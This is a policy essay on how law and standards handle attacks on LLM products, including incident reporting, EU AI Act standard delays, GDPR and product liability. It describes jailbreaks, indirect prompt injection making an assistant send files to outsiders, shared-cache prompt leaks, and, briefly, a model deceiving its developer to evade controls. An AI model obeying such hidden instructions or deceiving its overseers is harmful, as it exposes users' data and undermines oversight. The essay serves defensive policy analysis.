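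California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The second and third are loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights, but only if they lead to death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can require a report before anyone is hurt. The theft of a model's weights is therefore not a critical safety incident under SB 53 if nobody is injured, whereas the EU code expects a first report within five days.

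Several attacks and flaws usually trigger none of the duties in the table:

- a working jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause serious harm;
- a prompt injection that the vendor discovers before an attacker does;
- a hidden instruction that steals business secrets, but no personal data, from an assistant that customers use only in a browser;
- a backdoor that a developer finds before anyone activates it;
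- distillation through customer accounts;
- a substituted model or an inflated bill.

Whether the browser example must be reported depends on the size of the loss, since a large enough loss might count as serious harm to property. For a desktop app, the Cyber Resilience Act would require a report.

China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities in network products, which cover ordinary software, require suppliers to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it, even if no attack has occurred. It is uncertain whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw under those rules.

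### Should every jailbreak count?

The chip company NVIDIA argues against assigning CVE identifiers to AI models in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. The CVE system exists to track discrete weaknesses that someone can fix, whereas any model with unrestricted access is open to extraction, poisoning and adversarial queries. NVIDIA argues that an identifier for such a property "adds no actionable value".

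The number of jailbreaks supports this view. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple public techniques. Customers would learn little about what to do from thousands of vulnerability records for such flaws. The records would also burden a system already strained by the number of ordinary software flaws that AI tools now find. Participants at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) described the current demands as difficult to sustain.

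Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that without a proper reporting system, nobody outside the companies knows how common or serious jailbreaks are. Anthropic's confidential programme forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. Companies also grade reports about their own models, often by unpublished criteria, although a severe finding damages their reputation. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Lawmakers who rely on published cases therefore have incomplete information.

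These positions are compatible, because a jailbreak can be worth reporting without needing a CVE identifier. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes the broader term "flaw" for unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them by one standard, alert every affected developer and publish totals. FLARE-AI, a tool university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports to CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated software vulnerability reports since 1988, but developers are free to ignore it.

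A legal duty to report every known jailbreak could backfire, because a company could comply by searching less. Sistany uses CISA's June 2026 directive to show how a regulator can avoid this. Under the directive, a US federal agency's deadline to fix a flaw can start when the agency itself detects the flaw. This works because CISA had already required automatic reports from the agencies' systems, so it can see if an agency looks less. No authority has a comparable view of what AI developers find in their own models. A clearing house could provide part of that view, but only for flaws that outsiders discover.

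## Why rules arrive after the attacks

The AI Act's cybersecurity duty starts to apply to recruitment software in December 2027, more than five years after prompt injection was named. Much of the delay came from transition periods, late committee work and a political decision to postpone. The common explanation that technology moves faster than law is only partly true in this case, because usable descriptions of the attack existed early on.

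### The argument that rules must lag

The case for an unavoidable lag has four premises and a conclusion:

1. New classes of attack appear unpredictably as models gain abilities.
2. A rule against a class needs a stable description of it and a test that shows whether protection works.
3. Agreeing on a description and a test takes a minimum time.
4. Revising a finished rule is also slow.
5. Therefore the most recent classes of attack are always uncovered.

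David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can still change it easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 2022, few products let an LLM read strangers' text and act on it. By 2026, companies had built this ability into office software, programming tools and customer service.

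Gary Marchant, an American law professor, wrote about the "pacing problem" in a 2011 book on emerging technologies. He argued that many laws assume a technology won't change, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at updating those laws.

Faster procedures would reduce the pacing problem but would not solve Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators who act quickly still have to know which harms to expect and which protections work.

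### Prompt injection from name to duty

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in a blog post about attacks on GPT-3. The table counts months from that post, rounded to the nearest month.

| Date | Event | Months since naming |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2022 | Willison names prompt injection | 0 |
| 23 February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues describe the indirect form | 5 |
| 1 August 2023 | OWASP publishes version 1.0 of its LLM list, with prompt injection first | 11 |
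| 4 January 2024 | NIST AI 100-2 defines the direct and indirect forms | 16 |
| 13 June 2024 | The European Parliament and the Council sign the AI Act | 21 |
| 2 October 2024 | Work on prEN 18282 formally begins | 25 |
| 7 May 2026 | The draft goes to public enquiry | 44 |
| 15 July 2026 | The enquiry closes in Germany | 46 |
| 12 January 2027 | Planned publication of the standard | 52 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for listed high-risk uses | 63 |

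Almost 23 of the 63 months passed before the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act then gave companies two years to prepare for these high-risk duties, which is well over a third of the interval. Lawmakers would probably have granted this transition period whatever attacks existed. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties by another 16 months, about a quarter of the interval.

The history of Article 15 also suggests that lawmakers had some time to react. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 17 months before Willison's post, and its draft already listed data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. During the negotiations, lawmakers added model poisoning, model evasion and confidentiality attacks. They did not add prompt injection, although OWASP had ranked it first four months before the political agreement of December 2023. Much of the debate at that stage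 was about other matters, such as biometric surveillance and how to regulate general-purpose models.

### The timetable of the cybersecurity standard

In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked for the high-risk standards and set a deadline of April 2025. According to the German standards body's project page, work on CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity standard began on 2 October 2024, less than seven months before the deadline. The committee had existed since 2021, so some preparation may have come earlier.

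In June 2025, the Commission extended the deadline to August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that date too, according to the European Parliament timeline. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282* (2026) gives 27 August 2025 as the due date for sending the draft to public enquiry. The committee sent it on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late.

Part of the reason is that an earlier draft did not qualify as a harmonised standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission found the draft needed a series of improvements, and that the drafting team then began a comprehensive rewrite. The team aimed to finish a new version before Christmas 2025 and to deal with comments by the end of January 2026.

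The enquiry's closing date varied by country. *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026), from the Serbian standards body ISS, gives 6 July 2026, while Lithuania's entry, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), gives 14 July.

The public catalogues show no result. iTeh Standards lists the document as unpublished, still at the enquiry stage and planned for 12 January 2027, so the Commission cannot have cited it yet.

The timeline of the quality management standard, EN 18286, gives a rough idea of how long the remaining steps take. Its enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and CEN-CENELEC closed the formal vote in June. The Commission cited the standard on 14 October, giving it legal effect almost nine months after the enquiry closed. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the cybersecurity standard in early April 2027, about eight months before the first high-risk duties start.

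A vendor would have those eight months to run the required tests, fix what failed and complete its documentation. The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The cybersecurity standard might skip the formal vote, which would save time. But it also raises technical questions about attacks and defences that a standard on company organisation does not, and settling them could take longer.

### Can rule-makers see new classes coming?

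Classes of attack often follow from the features developers add to a product, so they are easier to anticipate than the exact wording of the next successful attack, which nobody can predict. An attacker can plant a false note in an agent's memory only if the agent has a memory, and can poison a tool's description only if the agent uses tools. Developers plan such features before release and could consider then how an outsider might exploit them.

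Prompt injection also resembled SQL injection, which programmers had dealt with since the late 1990s. The fix for SQL injection does not work for LLMs, but the resemblance was a reason to expect trouble as soon as an LLM read text from strangers.

Researchers described indirect prompt injection in February 2023, when assistants with access to company mailboxes were still rare. EchoLeak, a flaw that could let attackers extract data through Microsoft's Copilot, received its identifier in 2025. Rule-makers who followed the research could therefore have known about this class of attack about two years before one of its best-known examples was identified in a widely used product.

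The first premise is more convincing for specific attack methods than for classes of attack. For instance, it was hard to foresee which strings of characters would get past a model's refusals. A rule can name a class of attack without that information, but keeping a test up to date requires it.

### Does a rule need a stable description and a test?

A lack of definitions did not delay standards on prompt injection. NIST defined the direct and indirect forms separately in January 2024, nine months before the European project began, and the European draft of May 2026 makes the same distinction.

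A test with a pass mark is much harder to agree on, because adaptive attacks have broken most of the defences that researchers tested. The European draft has a chapter on testing, but the draft's introduction, which iTeh Standards reproduces, says that techniques are still evolving and are more mature for some types of system than for others. It also says that the draft's measures do not guarantee protection against all attacks.

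However, lawmakers do not have to wait for a test. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the ban covers tools that remove clothes from people in photographs. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

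According to Recital 12, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the ban also covers systems not built for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Providers must consider how users might get around the safeguards, and correct misuse they observe or others report. The EU therefore expects providers to deal with known jailbreaks for this one kind of content.

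No harmonised standard supports this ban. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. An inspector and a provider could disagree about what is sufficient, so the ban has a verification gap. But a provider that does nothing about a widely known jailbreak clearly risks a fine. The second premise therefore holds for rules that an inspector can check by an agreed method, but not for all rules.

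### How long agreement has to take

OWASP published its list less than 11 months after the attack was named. If the European standard appears as planned in January 2027, it will have taken 27 months from the start of the project. OWASP had a much easier task because it did not have to set a test, win the approval of national standards bodies or satisfy a regulator.

Standards can take a long time even when the technology is not new. In February 2025, the European Commission requested standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, which deals mostly with ordinary software and devices. The first one appeared on 18 November 2026, more than 21 months later, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It contains general principles, and more than 30 standards are in preparation, many for particular types of product.

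Europe already has a baseline standard for AI security, ETSI's EN 304 223. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports that national standards bodies approved it. EN 304 223 was published before prEN 18282 reached its public enquiry, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, so the Commission did not have to check it against Article 15.

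A harmonised standard needs that check because it has legal effect. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and relied on the European Commission to monitor how standards bodies write them. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials are registered as observers on the AI standards committee. It also said that about a dozen officials reviewed every draft then in preparation in February 2025.

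The Commission now also assesses each requested standard before the public enquiry. This probably delayed the cybersecurity draft in the short term. But without the early check, the committee might have taken the weaker version through the enquiry and a vote, and the Commission might then have refused to cite it.

Reaching consensus also takes time. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in November 2025. According to ETUC, the separate draft on risk management alone had drawn more than 400 requests to reconsider decisions. A smaller committee would finish sooner, but companies and public-interest groups outside it would have less reason to accept the result.

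The minimum time needed to produce a rule therefore depends on its purpose. A list of warnings can appear within a year. A rule that shifts the burden of proof from a company to a regulator takes longer, and should, because a mistake would protect companies whose products are insecure.

### Skipping the final vote

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to shorten the process through exceptional measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft is positive, the organisations can publish the standard without a formal vote, leaving the comments from the enquiry for the next version.

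The announcement does not name the six drafts, but the cybersecurity draft is a likely candidate because it was already overdue when CEN and CENELEC adopted the measures. EN 18286 still went through a formal vote.

Skipping the vote would matter most for agents. Nannini and colleagues note that a survey of attacks on agents by Kim and colleagues, like OWASP's agent list, came too late for the draft's working texts. They also found that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

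The OWASP list came out slightly too late for the draft. It appeared in December 2025, during the rewrite, and the period for resolving comments was scheduled to end in late January. An expert could in principle have proposed additions from the list, but the team was trying to finish an overdue text and had little reason to accept new topics.

Suppose a security researcher used the 2026 enquiry to propose a test for tool misuse, in which an attacker gets an agent to use a permitted tool for a harmful purpose. If the organisations skip the vote, the first edition will not contain that test. They have promised to start on the next version immediately after publishing the first. If that version took as long as the first, it would appear in spring 2029. A revision should be quicker than a new standard, but the proposal could still wait well over a year.

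Publishing without the changes may still be the better choice. Vendors would have an agreed method for addressing poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks before the duties start, and could add their own tests for agents. But a vendor might follow the first edition, receive the presumption of conformity and do nothing more. The presumption applies only to requirements that the standard covers, so a regulator could still argue that it doesn't extend to tool misuse. The vendor would reply that the standard was supposed to cover all of Article 15(5).

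Revision is usually slow, but legislation can change faster than a standard when governments consider a matter urgent. The Commission proposed the amendment to the AI Act on 19 November 2025. The final regulation is dated 8 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Parliament and the Council agreed on new dates and a new ban in less than eight months, while the original Act took more than three years.

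### Too few experts and too little data

The Commission's representatives told the November 2025 meeting that a shortage of technical expertise was largely responsible for the delays to the standards. The workload makes this explanation plausible. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal, counted 35 documents in development at the European committee in July 2026. Few people understand both LLM attacks and the drafting of standards, and AI companies probably compete for the same people.

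Drafters also lack incident data. To decide how much testing to require, a committee would want to know how often attackers use a technique, which products they target and what the attacks cost. Most of the main reporting duties apply only after someone exploits a flaw or causes serious harm, and many vendors do not accept reports of jailbreaks. The format for sharing such information is also unsettled. ISO/IEC 25870, a planned international standard on what an AI incident report should contain, is still in development, according to Luxembourg's data sheet.

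Data is scarcer for some attacks than for others. Researchers can demonstrate prompt injection in public with few resources, so drafters had plenty of laboratory evidence of it. They have much less evidence of poisoned training data, which a developer might never notice, and of false bills, because the supplier controls the records.

### Industry influence

Companies that will have to follow the standards help write them. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that the European bodies writing AI standards were heavily skewed towards the technology industry. The group later complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work.

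Outsiders have difficulty checking this because the public has no access to the committee's agendas, minutes or list of members. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, the responsible department answered that it held no documents showing them. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho credited the Commission with clarifying its role and its efforts at inclusiveness, but found that important questions about transparency remained. On 27 November 2026, she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

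CEN and CENELEC reply that the committee has the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, including small companies, academics and non-profits. Consumer groups and trade unions attended the November 2025 meeting. Participation can be this wide even if companies that can afford to send staff do most of the drafting.

None of this shows that industry caused the delay. Some companies gain from a late standard because it puts off their costs. Others lose because, without a standard, they have to use the Act's general wording to argue that their products comply. Industry could more easily influence the standard's content than its timing, for instance by getting it to let testers assume a weak attacker. The minutes would help settle whether that happened.

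### Why the EU postponed the duties

The reasons listed in the amending law's second recital are the late standards and member states' delays in setting up the authorities and assessment procedures that the Act requires. Together, these made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected.

The Commission's original proposal tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, so a slow standards committee could have delayed them on its own. The final text sets fixed dates, so the duties will start in December 2027 even if the cybersecurity standard is late again, unless lawmakers postpone them a second time.

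The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have started for recruitment and the other listed uses. Until then, a recruitment vendor had to prepare for duties it could reasonably expect to disappear.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too heavy. Someone who wants stronger protection could make almost the same complaint, because the extra 16 months only give the standards committee longer to decide what a vendor has to do about prompt injection.

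The delay was partly practical rather than purely political, since Article 15 would have been difficult to enforce in August 2026 without a standard. A large developer could have paid lawyers and security testers to build its own case for compliance, but a small vendor could not. Lawmakers could still have started the duty on time and limited fines for the first year, or applied it first to simple measures that an inspector can already check, such as restricting which tools an agent may use after it reads untrusted text.

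### Old assumptions in a new law

A rule whose text is still relevant can also fall behind because the world it was written for has changed. Mayoral-Vilches (2026) makes this argument about the Cyber Resilience Act in *Certifying Ghosts*. The Commission proposed the Act on 15 September 2022, three days after Willison named prompt injection and 11 weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The paper covers AI agents that find and exploit flaws in ordinary products, and expressly excludes attacks on AI systems.

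The paper identifies four assumptions that the law never states:

- Finding vulnerabilities takes slow, skilled human work.
- A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day it goes on sale.
- Exploitation is rare enough to notice.
- Manufacturers can fix flaws as fast as others discover them.

Mayoral-Vilches argues that the law can cope if the first assumption fails. If AI tools find far more flaws, a manufacturer can still comply by fixing the most dangerous ones first and recording why. The failures of the other three assumptions are worse. An unchanged product can pass its assessment and become easy to attack the following week because a new AI tool finds a flaw that testers missed. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities also becomes less useful if automated attacks are constant.

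The main evidence on speed is a collection of 3,549 pairs of vulnerabilities and exploits. The median time until an exploit appeared fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 days in 2021, 5.3 days by 2023 and zero by 2025. AI agents cannot be the main cause, because the steepest part of this fall came before they were good at hacking. Mayoral-Vilches accepts that the time was already shrinking before they arrived.

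The figures include only vulnerabilities for which someone produced an exploit, so they do not show that attackers use the typical flaw on its first day. If the years refer to when each flaw became public, part of the fall is also a statistical effect, because slow exploits have had eight years to appear for flaws from 2018 but little more than one for flaws from 2025.

Mayoral-Vilches recommends that AI security agents check products continuously, and works for Alias Robotics, a company that develops such agents and would benefit if regulators agreed. The paper also makes the law sound more static than it is. As the paper explains, manufacturers have to update their risk assessment as appropriate during a product's support period and fix vulnerabilities without delay, so its criticism of the law applies mainly to the assessment before sale.

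That narrower point also matters for LLM products. A vendor might test an e-mail assistant against the best prompt injections known in January and sell it in February. If a better attack appears in March, the test result is out of date even though the assistant hasn't changed. The draft AI standard addresses this by specifying which events call for a new test, and the publication of a new attack should count as one.

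### Are the newest attacks always the uncovered ones?

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) partly tests the conclusion. It records which of 24 risks were addressed in each of 684 American federal documents on AI, dated from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents often addressed the security of AI systems but rarely covered risks from several agents interacting, a much newer concern, and seldom in detail.

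This fits the argument, but newness is not the only explanation, because environmental harm was also among the neglected risks and has long been known. Political interest probably matters as much as age. Even risks that are mentioned often may not be addressed. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described clear measures.

The study is a limited test of coverage. It includes proposals that never became law and leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. The researchers used an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the documents after comparing several models with human reviewers on six of the documents.

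Even if some recent classes are always uncovered, the argument does not establish how many. A result from queueing theory called Little's law gives the long-run average:

*N* = *λ* × *W*

Here *λ* is the number of new attack classes per year, *W* is the average number of years until a rule covers a class, and *N* is the average number of uncovered classes. If a new class appears every 18 months, *λ* is two-thirds. If rules took as long to cover every class as they took to cover prompt injection, about 5.2 years, an average of 3.5 classes would be uncovered. Cutting the delay to two years would reduce this to 1.3.

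The rate of one class every 18 months is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real rate. But the formula shows that a permanent lag can be short. Broad duties could shorten it further if courts read them as covering attack classes that nobody has named yet.

### The case for waiting

Early rules can also be wrong. A standard written in 2023 might well have recommended filters that search for suspicious phrases, or a system prompt that tells the model to ignore instructions in documents. Vendors would have bought and certified these defences, and researchers would then have shown how to get around them. A standard finished before March 2025 could not have taken into account CaMeL, a design that appeared that month and stops planted text from adding steps to an agent's plan.

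Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to correct when their consequences are uncertain. OWASP's lists are easy to correct because they are voluntary and OWASP can revise them whenever it likes. It published a new edition of the LLM list for 2025 and a separate list for agents that December. A vendor that wanted to protect its customers could learn about prompt injection from OWASP within a year of the attack being named, but other vendors were free to ignore the lists.

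The risk of choosing a bad defence is a good reason to delay detailed technical requirements, but a much weaker reason to delay requiring vendors to limit the damage from hidden instructions. The EU could have imposed that duty without deciding which filter or design vendors should use, since Article 15 sets a goal and leaves the technique to a standard.

The high-risk duties mostly exempt systems that are already on sale when the duties take effect. The 16 extra months therefore let vendors sell more recruitment systems that may never have to meet Article 15, however good the standard eventually is.

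## Whether general security duties fill the gaps

A recruitment system that never has to meet Article 15 of the AI Act still has to comply with data protection law, which requires companies to keep applicants' data secure. That law doesn't mention attacks on language models, but arguably it doesn't need to, because a duty to keep data secure covers every way of stealing it, including ways nobody has invented yet. If so, in most cases it does no harm when AI rules fail to name an attack.

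Several governments hold a similar view. The European Commission (2026) says the EU's cybersecurity laws are robust to new technologies and threats, provided they are implemented effectively. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have published joint guidance on AI agents, which according to the National Law Review treats existing security models as a strong foundation.

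### Personal data under the GDPR

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires security measures for personal data to be "appropriate" given the risk to people, the state of the art and the cost. It binds both the company that decides how to use the data (the controller) and any company that handles the data on the controller's behalf (a processor). If an employer uses a recruitment vendor that rents a model on another company's servers, all three companies can have this duty.

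The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has applied the article to a kind of attack that its text does not mention. In 2018, attackers broke into British Airways' systems and changed its website to copy customers' card details. The office fined the airline £20 million in 2020, finding that it could have limited staff access, tested its systems more rigorously and protected accounts with multi-factor authentication.

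The EU's Court of Justice has also eased the problem of proof. *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) concerned hackers who published the Bulgarian tax agency's data on millions of people. The court held that a leak does not in itself show that security was inadequate, but the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate.

### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives consumers if it misleads them about something that matters to their decisions, for instance by promising security it does not provide. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. In 2015, a federal appeals court accepted that poor data security can be unfair.

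In 2018, another appeals court showed the weakness of such a broad duty. The FTC had ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a reasonable security programme after a file of patient data leaked. The court set the order aside because the order did not require the company to do or stop doing anything specific.

At the end of September 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Curi (2026) then reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had sent both companies formal demands for documents. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) reported that the demands, each more than 50 pages long, cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing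 materials and privacy policies, and that the agency also planned to make top AI executives testify about their products. The requests for marketing materials and privacy policies suggest that the FTC may compare what the companies promised with what they did.

State authorities have used general laws in the same way. Besides the letter from 15 attorneys general and California's subpoena, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 20 August, according to Dempsey. So far, the authorities have demanded evidence about past incidents. None of the reports describes an authority ordering a company to change its security or finding that it broke the law.

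Congress could either expand or limit liability in this area. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents. EPIC, a privacy group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, criticises a different Senate proposal in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*. That proposal would limit both the liability of major technology firms and the states' power to act against them.

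### What "state of the art" demands

The GDPR and the NIS2 directive both refer to the state of the art. The phrase lets a duty become stricter as defences improve, without any change in the law. Germany's Constitutional Court approved this kind of drafting in 1978, in a case about the Kalkar nuclear reactor, and distinguished three levels of strictness. Applied to an office e-mail assistant, they might mean the following:

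- **Generally accepted rules of technology:** what most practitioners already do, such as scanning incoming messages for suspicious text.
- **State of the art:** the most effective measures available, even if few companies use them yet, such as blocking certain tools after the assistant has read a stranger's text.
- **State of science and technology:** whatever researchers consider necessary, even if nobody can build it yet, such as a model that reliably separates instructions from data.

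At the strictest level, an operator who cannot take a necessary precaution must not go ahead. EU security law generally uses the middle level, so it does not ban a product just because no perfect defence exists. But the law does not specify which measures belong to that level in a given year. A vendor and a regulator could easily disagree about whether it includes a design like CaMeL, which limits an agent's tools but cannot handle every task.

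Lawyers call this approach technology-neutral drafting. The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops argued in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006) that lawmakers have to balance the durability of general wording against legal certainty. The American scholar Paul Ohm went further in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), arguing that laws that go out of date have an advantage because they force legislators to look at a technology again. A general security duty does not force that review, so lawmakers might never have to decide what vendors owe their customers when a hidden instruction succeeds.

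### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software, even if they were not at fault. It covers products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December 2026", but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December". Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

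Because it is a directive, each member state has to write it into national law by that date. The law firm Covington (2025), in an overview updated on 17 August 2026, counted three countries that had done so (Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania) and eight that had published bills.

The directive suits attacks on LLM products in several ways. It covers software whether customers install it or use it online, so it applies to an assistant that falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act because it runs in a browser. A cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective, and the manufacturer's liability is not reduced because an attacker exploited that weakness. The supplier of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the developer of the underlying model.

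Claimants can also prove their case more easily than in an ordinary lawsuit. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose evidence. If the case is still too complex to prove, for instance because the claimant would have to explain how an AI system works internally, the claimant only has to show that a defect was likely.

However, only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. Financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination does not create a claim on its own. For example, if a hidden instruction makes someone's AI assistant delete the family's photographs, the owner may be entitled to compensation under the directive, but not if the instruction makes the assistant send them to a stranger.

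Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Covington lists nine countries that are keeping this defence and one, Finland, whose draft law omits it. The defence does not cover known defects, even those that nobody can fully repair, so it would be weak for prompt injection, which researchers have described publicly since 2022.

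A vendor could still argue that the assistant is not defective, because the test is the safety the public is entitled to expect and no assistant resists every injection. A warning in the manual would not be enough to win that argument, since under the directive's recitals warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

The EU also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in other kinds of claim, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability legislation after the recent incidents with AI agents.

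### A leak through a shared cache

Suppose a recruiter asks the recruitment assistant about a named applicant's sick leave. Another customer of the same servers guesses the wording and sends it as a prompt. The quick answer shows that the guess was right, which leaks the applicant's health data to that customer.

Article 32 of the GDPR covers this leak and, unlike Article 15 of the AI Act, directly binds the company that runs the servers. The company should have considered beforehand whether one customer could learn another's prompts, and separate caches were an obvious remedy. But the article doesn't mention caches, and it lets a company take cost into account. Separate caches make answers slower, and a company could have decided in good faith that preventing a leak that requires the attacker to guess the prompt didn't justify the delay.

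A court would probably look at what other companies did. The audit by Gu and colleagues suggests that sharing a cache between customers was neither universal nor unusual in 2024. But common practice is not always a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) discusses a 1932 American case in which tugboats without working radio receivers missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tugs carried radios, but the court held the owners liable because a radio cost little compared with the cargo.

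The applicant has almost no chance of proving any of this, because the attack changes nothing the applicant can see and the attacker's prompts look like ordinary requests. The Court of Justice's rule on proof helps only after someone suspects a breach. A data protection authority could inspect the cache settings, but it would need a reason to look. Article 32 had applied for more than six years when Gu and colleagues found the leak. Its broad duty covered the leak, but several providers changed their systems only after hearing from the researchers.

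Other duties add little. The FTC could treat the leak as deception if the provider had promised to keep customers' data separate. The GDPR would not apply if the leaked prompt contained a business plan instead of personal data.

### An instruction hidden in an e-mail

An injected instruction is easier to prove. If one makes an AI office assistant send a client's file to an outsider, the message usually remains in the mailbox and the client may eventually find out. As controller of the client's data, the employer would have to show that its security measures were appropriate. A careful employer would have restricted what the assistant could send without approval and kept records of what it read before acting.

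If the vendor that designed the assistant runs it on its own servers, the vendor is normally a processor and has the same duty as the employer. If the vendor only sells software that the employer installs, and never handles the data, Article 32 does not bind it, even though it is the company best able to fix the product.

In an American negligence case, the court would ask what a reasonable company would have done. Learned Hand, who decided the tugboat case, later expressed the comparison as a formula, under which a company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

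*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose approving outgoing files by hand costs a firm $5,000 a year in working time. If the yearly chance of a serious leak is 1% and the loss would be $2 million, the expected loss is $20,000, and the firm should have required approval. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $2,000, and the firm did nothing wrong. Nobody has good data on how often such attacks succeed in real offices, so each side could bring an expert with a different estimate of *P*.

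Lawyers disagree about negligence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued AI providers, argues that consumer-protection and product-liability law already provide much of what is needed to hold AI companies liable. The law professor Ryan Calo expects that claimants will have to prove negligence, which is harder while norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging, but he thinks such cases can still push companies to test better. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the common law's most general and flexible basis for a claim, but mainly for physical injury. American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which are what a stolen file usually causes.

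### Do language models break these duties by their nature?

Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, approaches general duties from the opposite side. If they really cover LLMs, LLMs may be unable to comply. The paper deals with LLMs that help to write or run security systems, for example by producing code or monitoring a network, and begins with five norms of good security engineering:

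- do not rely on secrecy to protect the core of a system;
- follow best practice;
- follow the state of the art where possible;
- understand every component and its weaknesses;
- be available when needed.

Ludvigsen argues that LLMs fit none of these norms, because they sometimes give wrong answers and their makers cannot fully explain how they work. Even 99% accuracy would be too low for a system that handles thousands of queries a second, since just 1,000 a second would produce 864,000 wrong answers a day.

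The paper then connects these norms to EU law. It argues that the Cyber Resilience Act demands precision that LLMs lack, and that NIS2 requires state-of-the-art risk management. It concludes that LLM-based AI cannot satisfy either law or Article 15 of the AI Act. Ludvigsen prefers symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules and gives predictable answers. For anyone who uses an LLM anyway, the paper suggests surrounding it with other systems, exceeding the legal minimum or keeping it out of certain roles.

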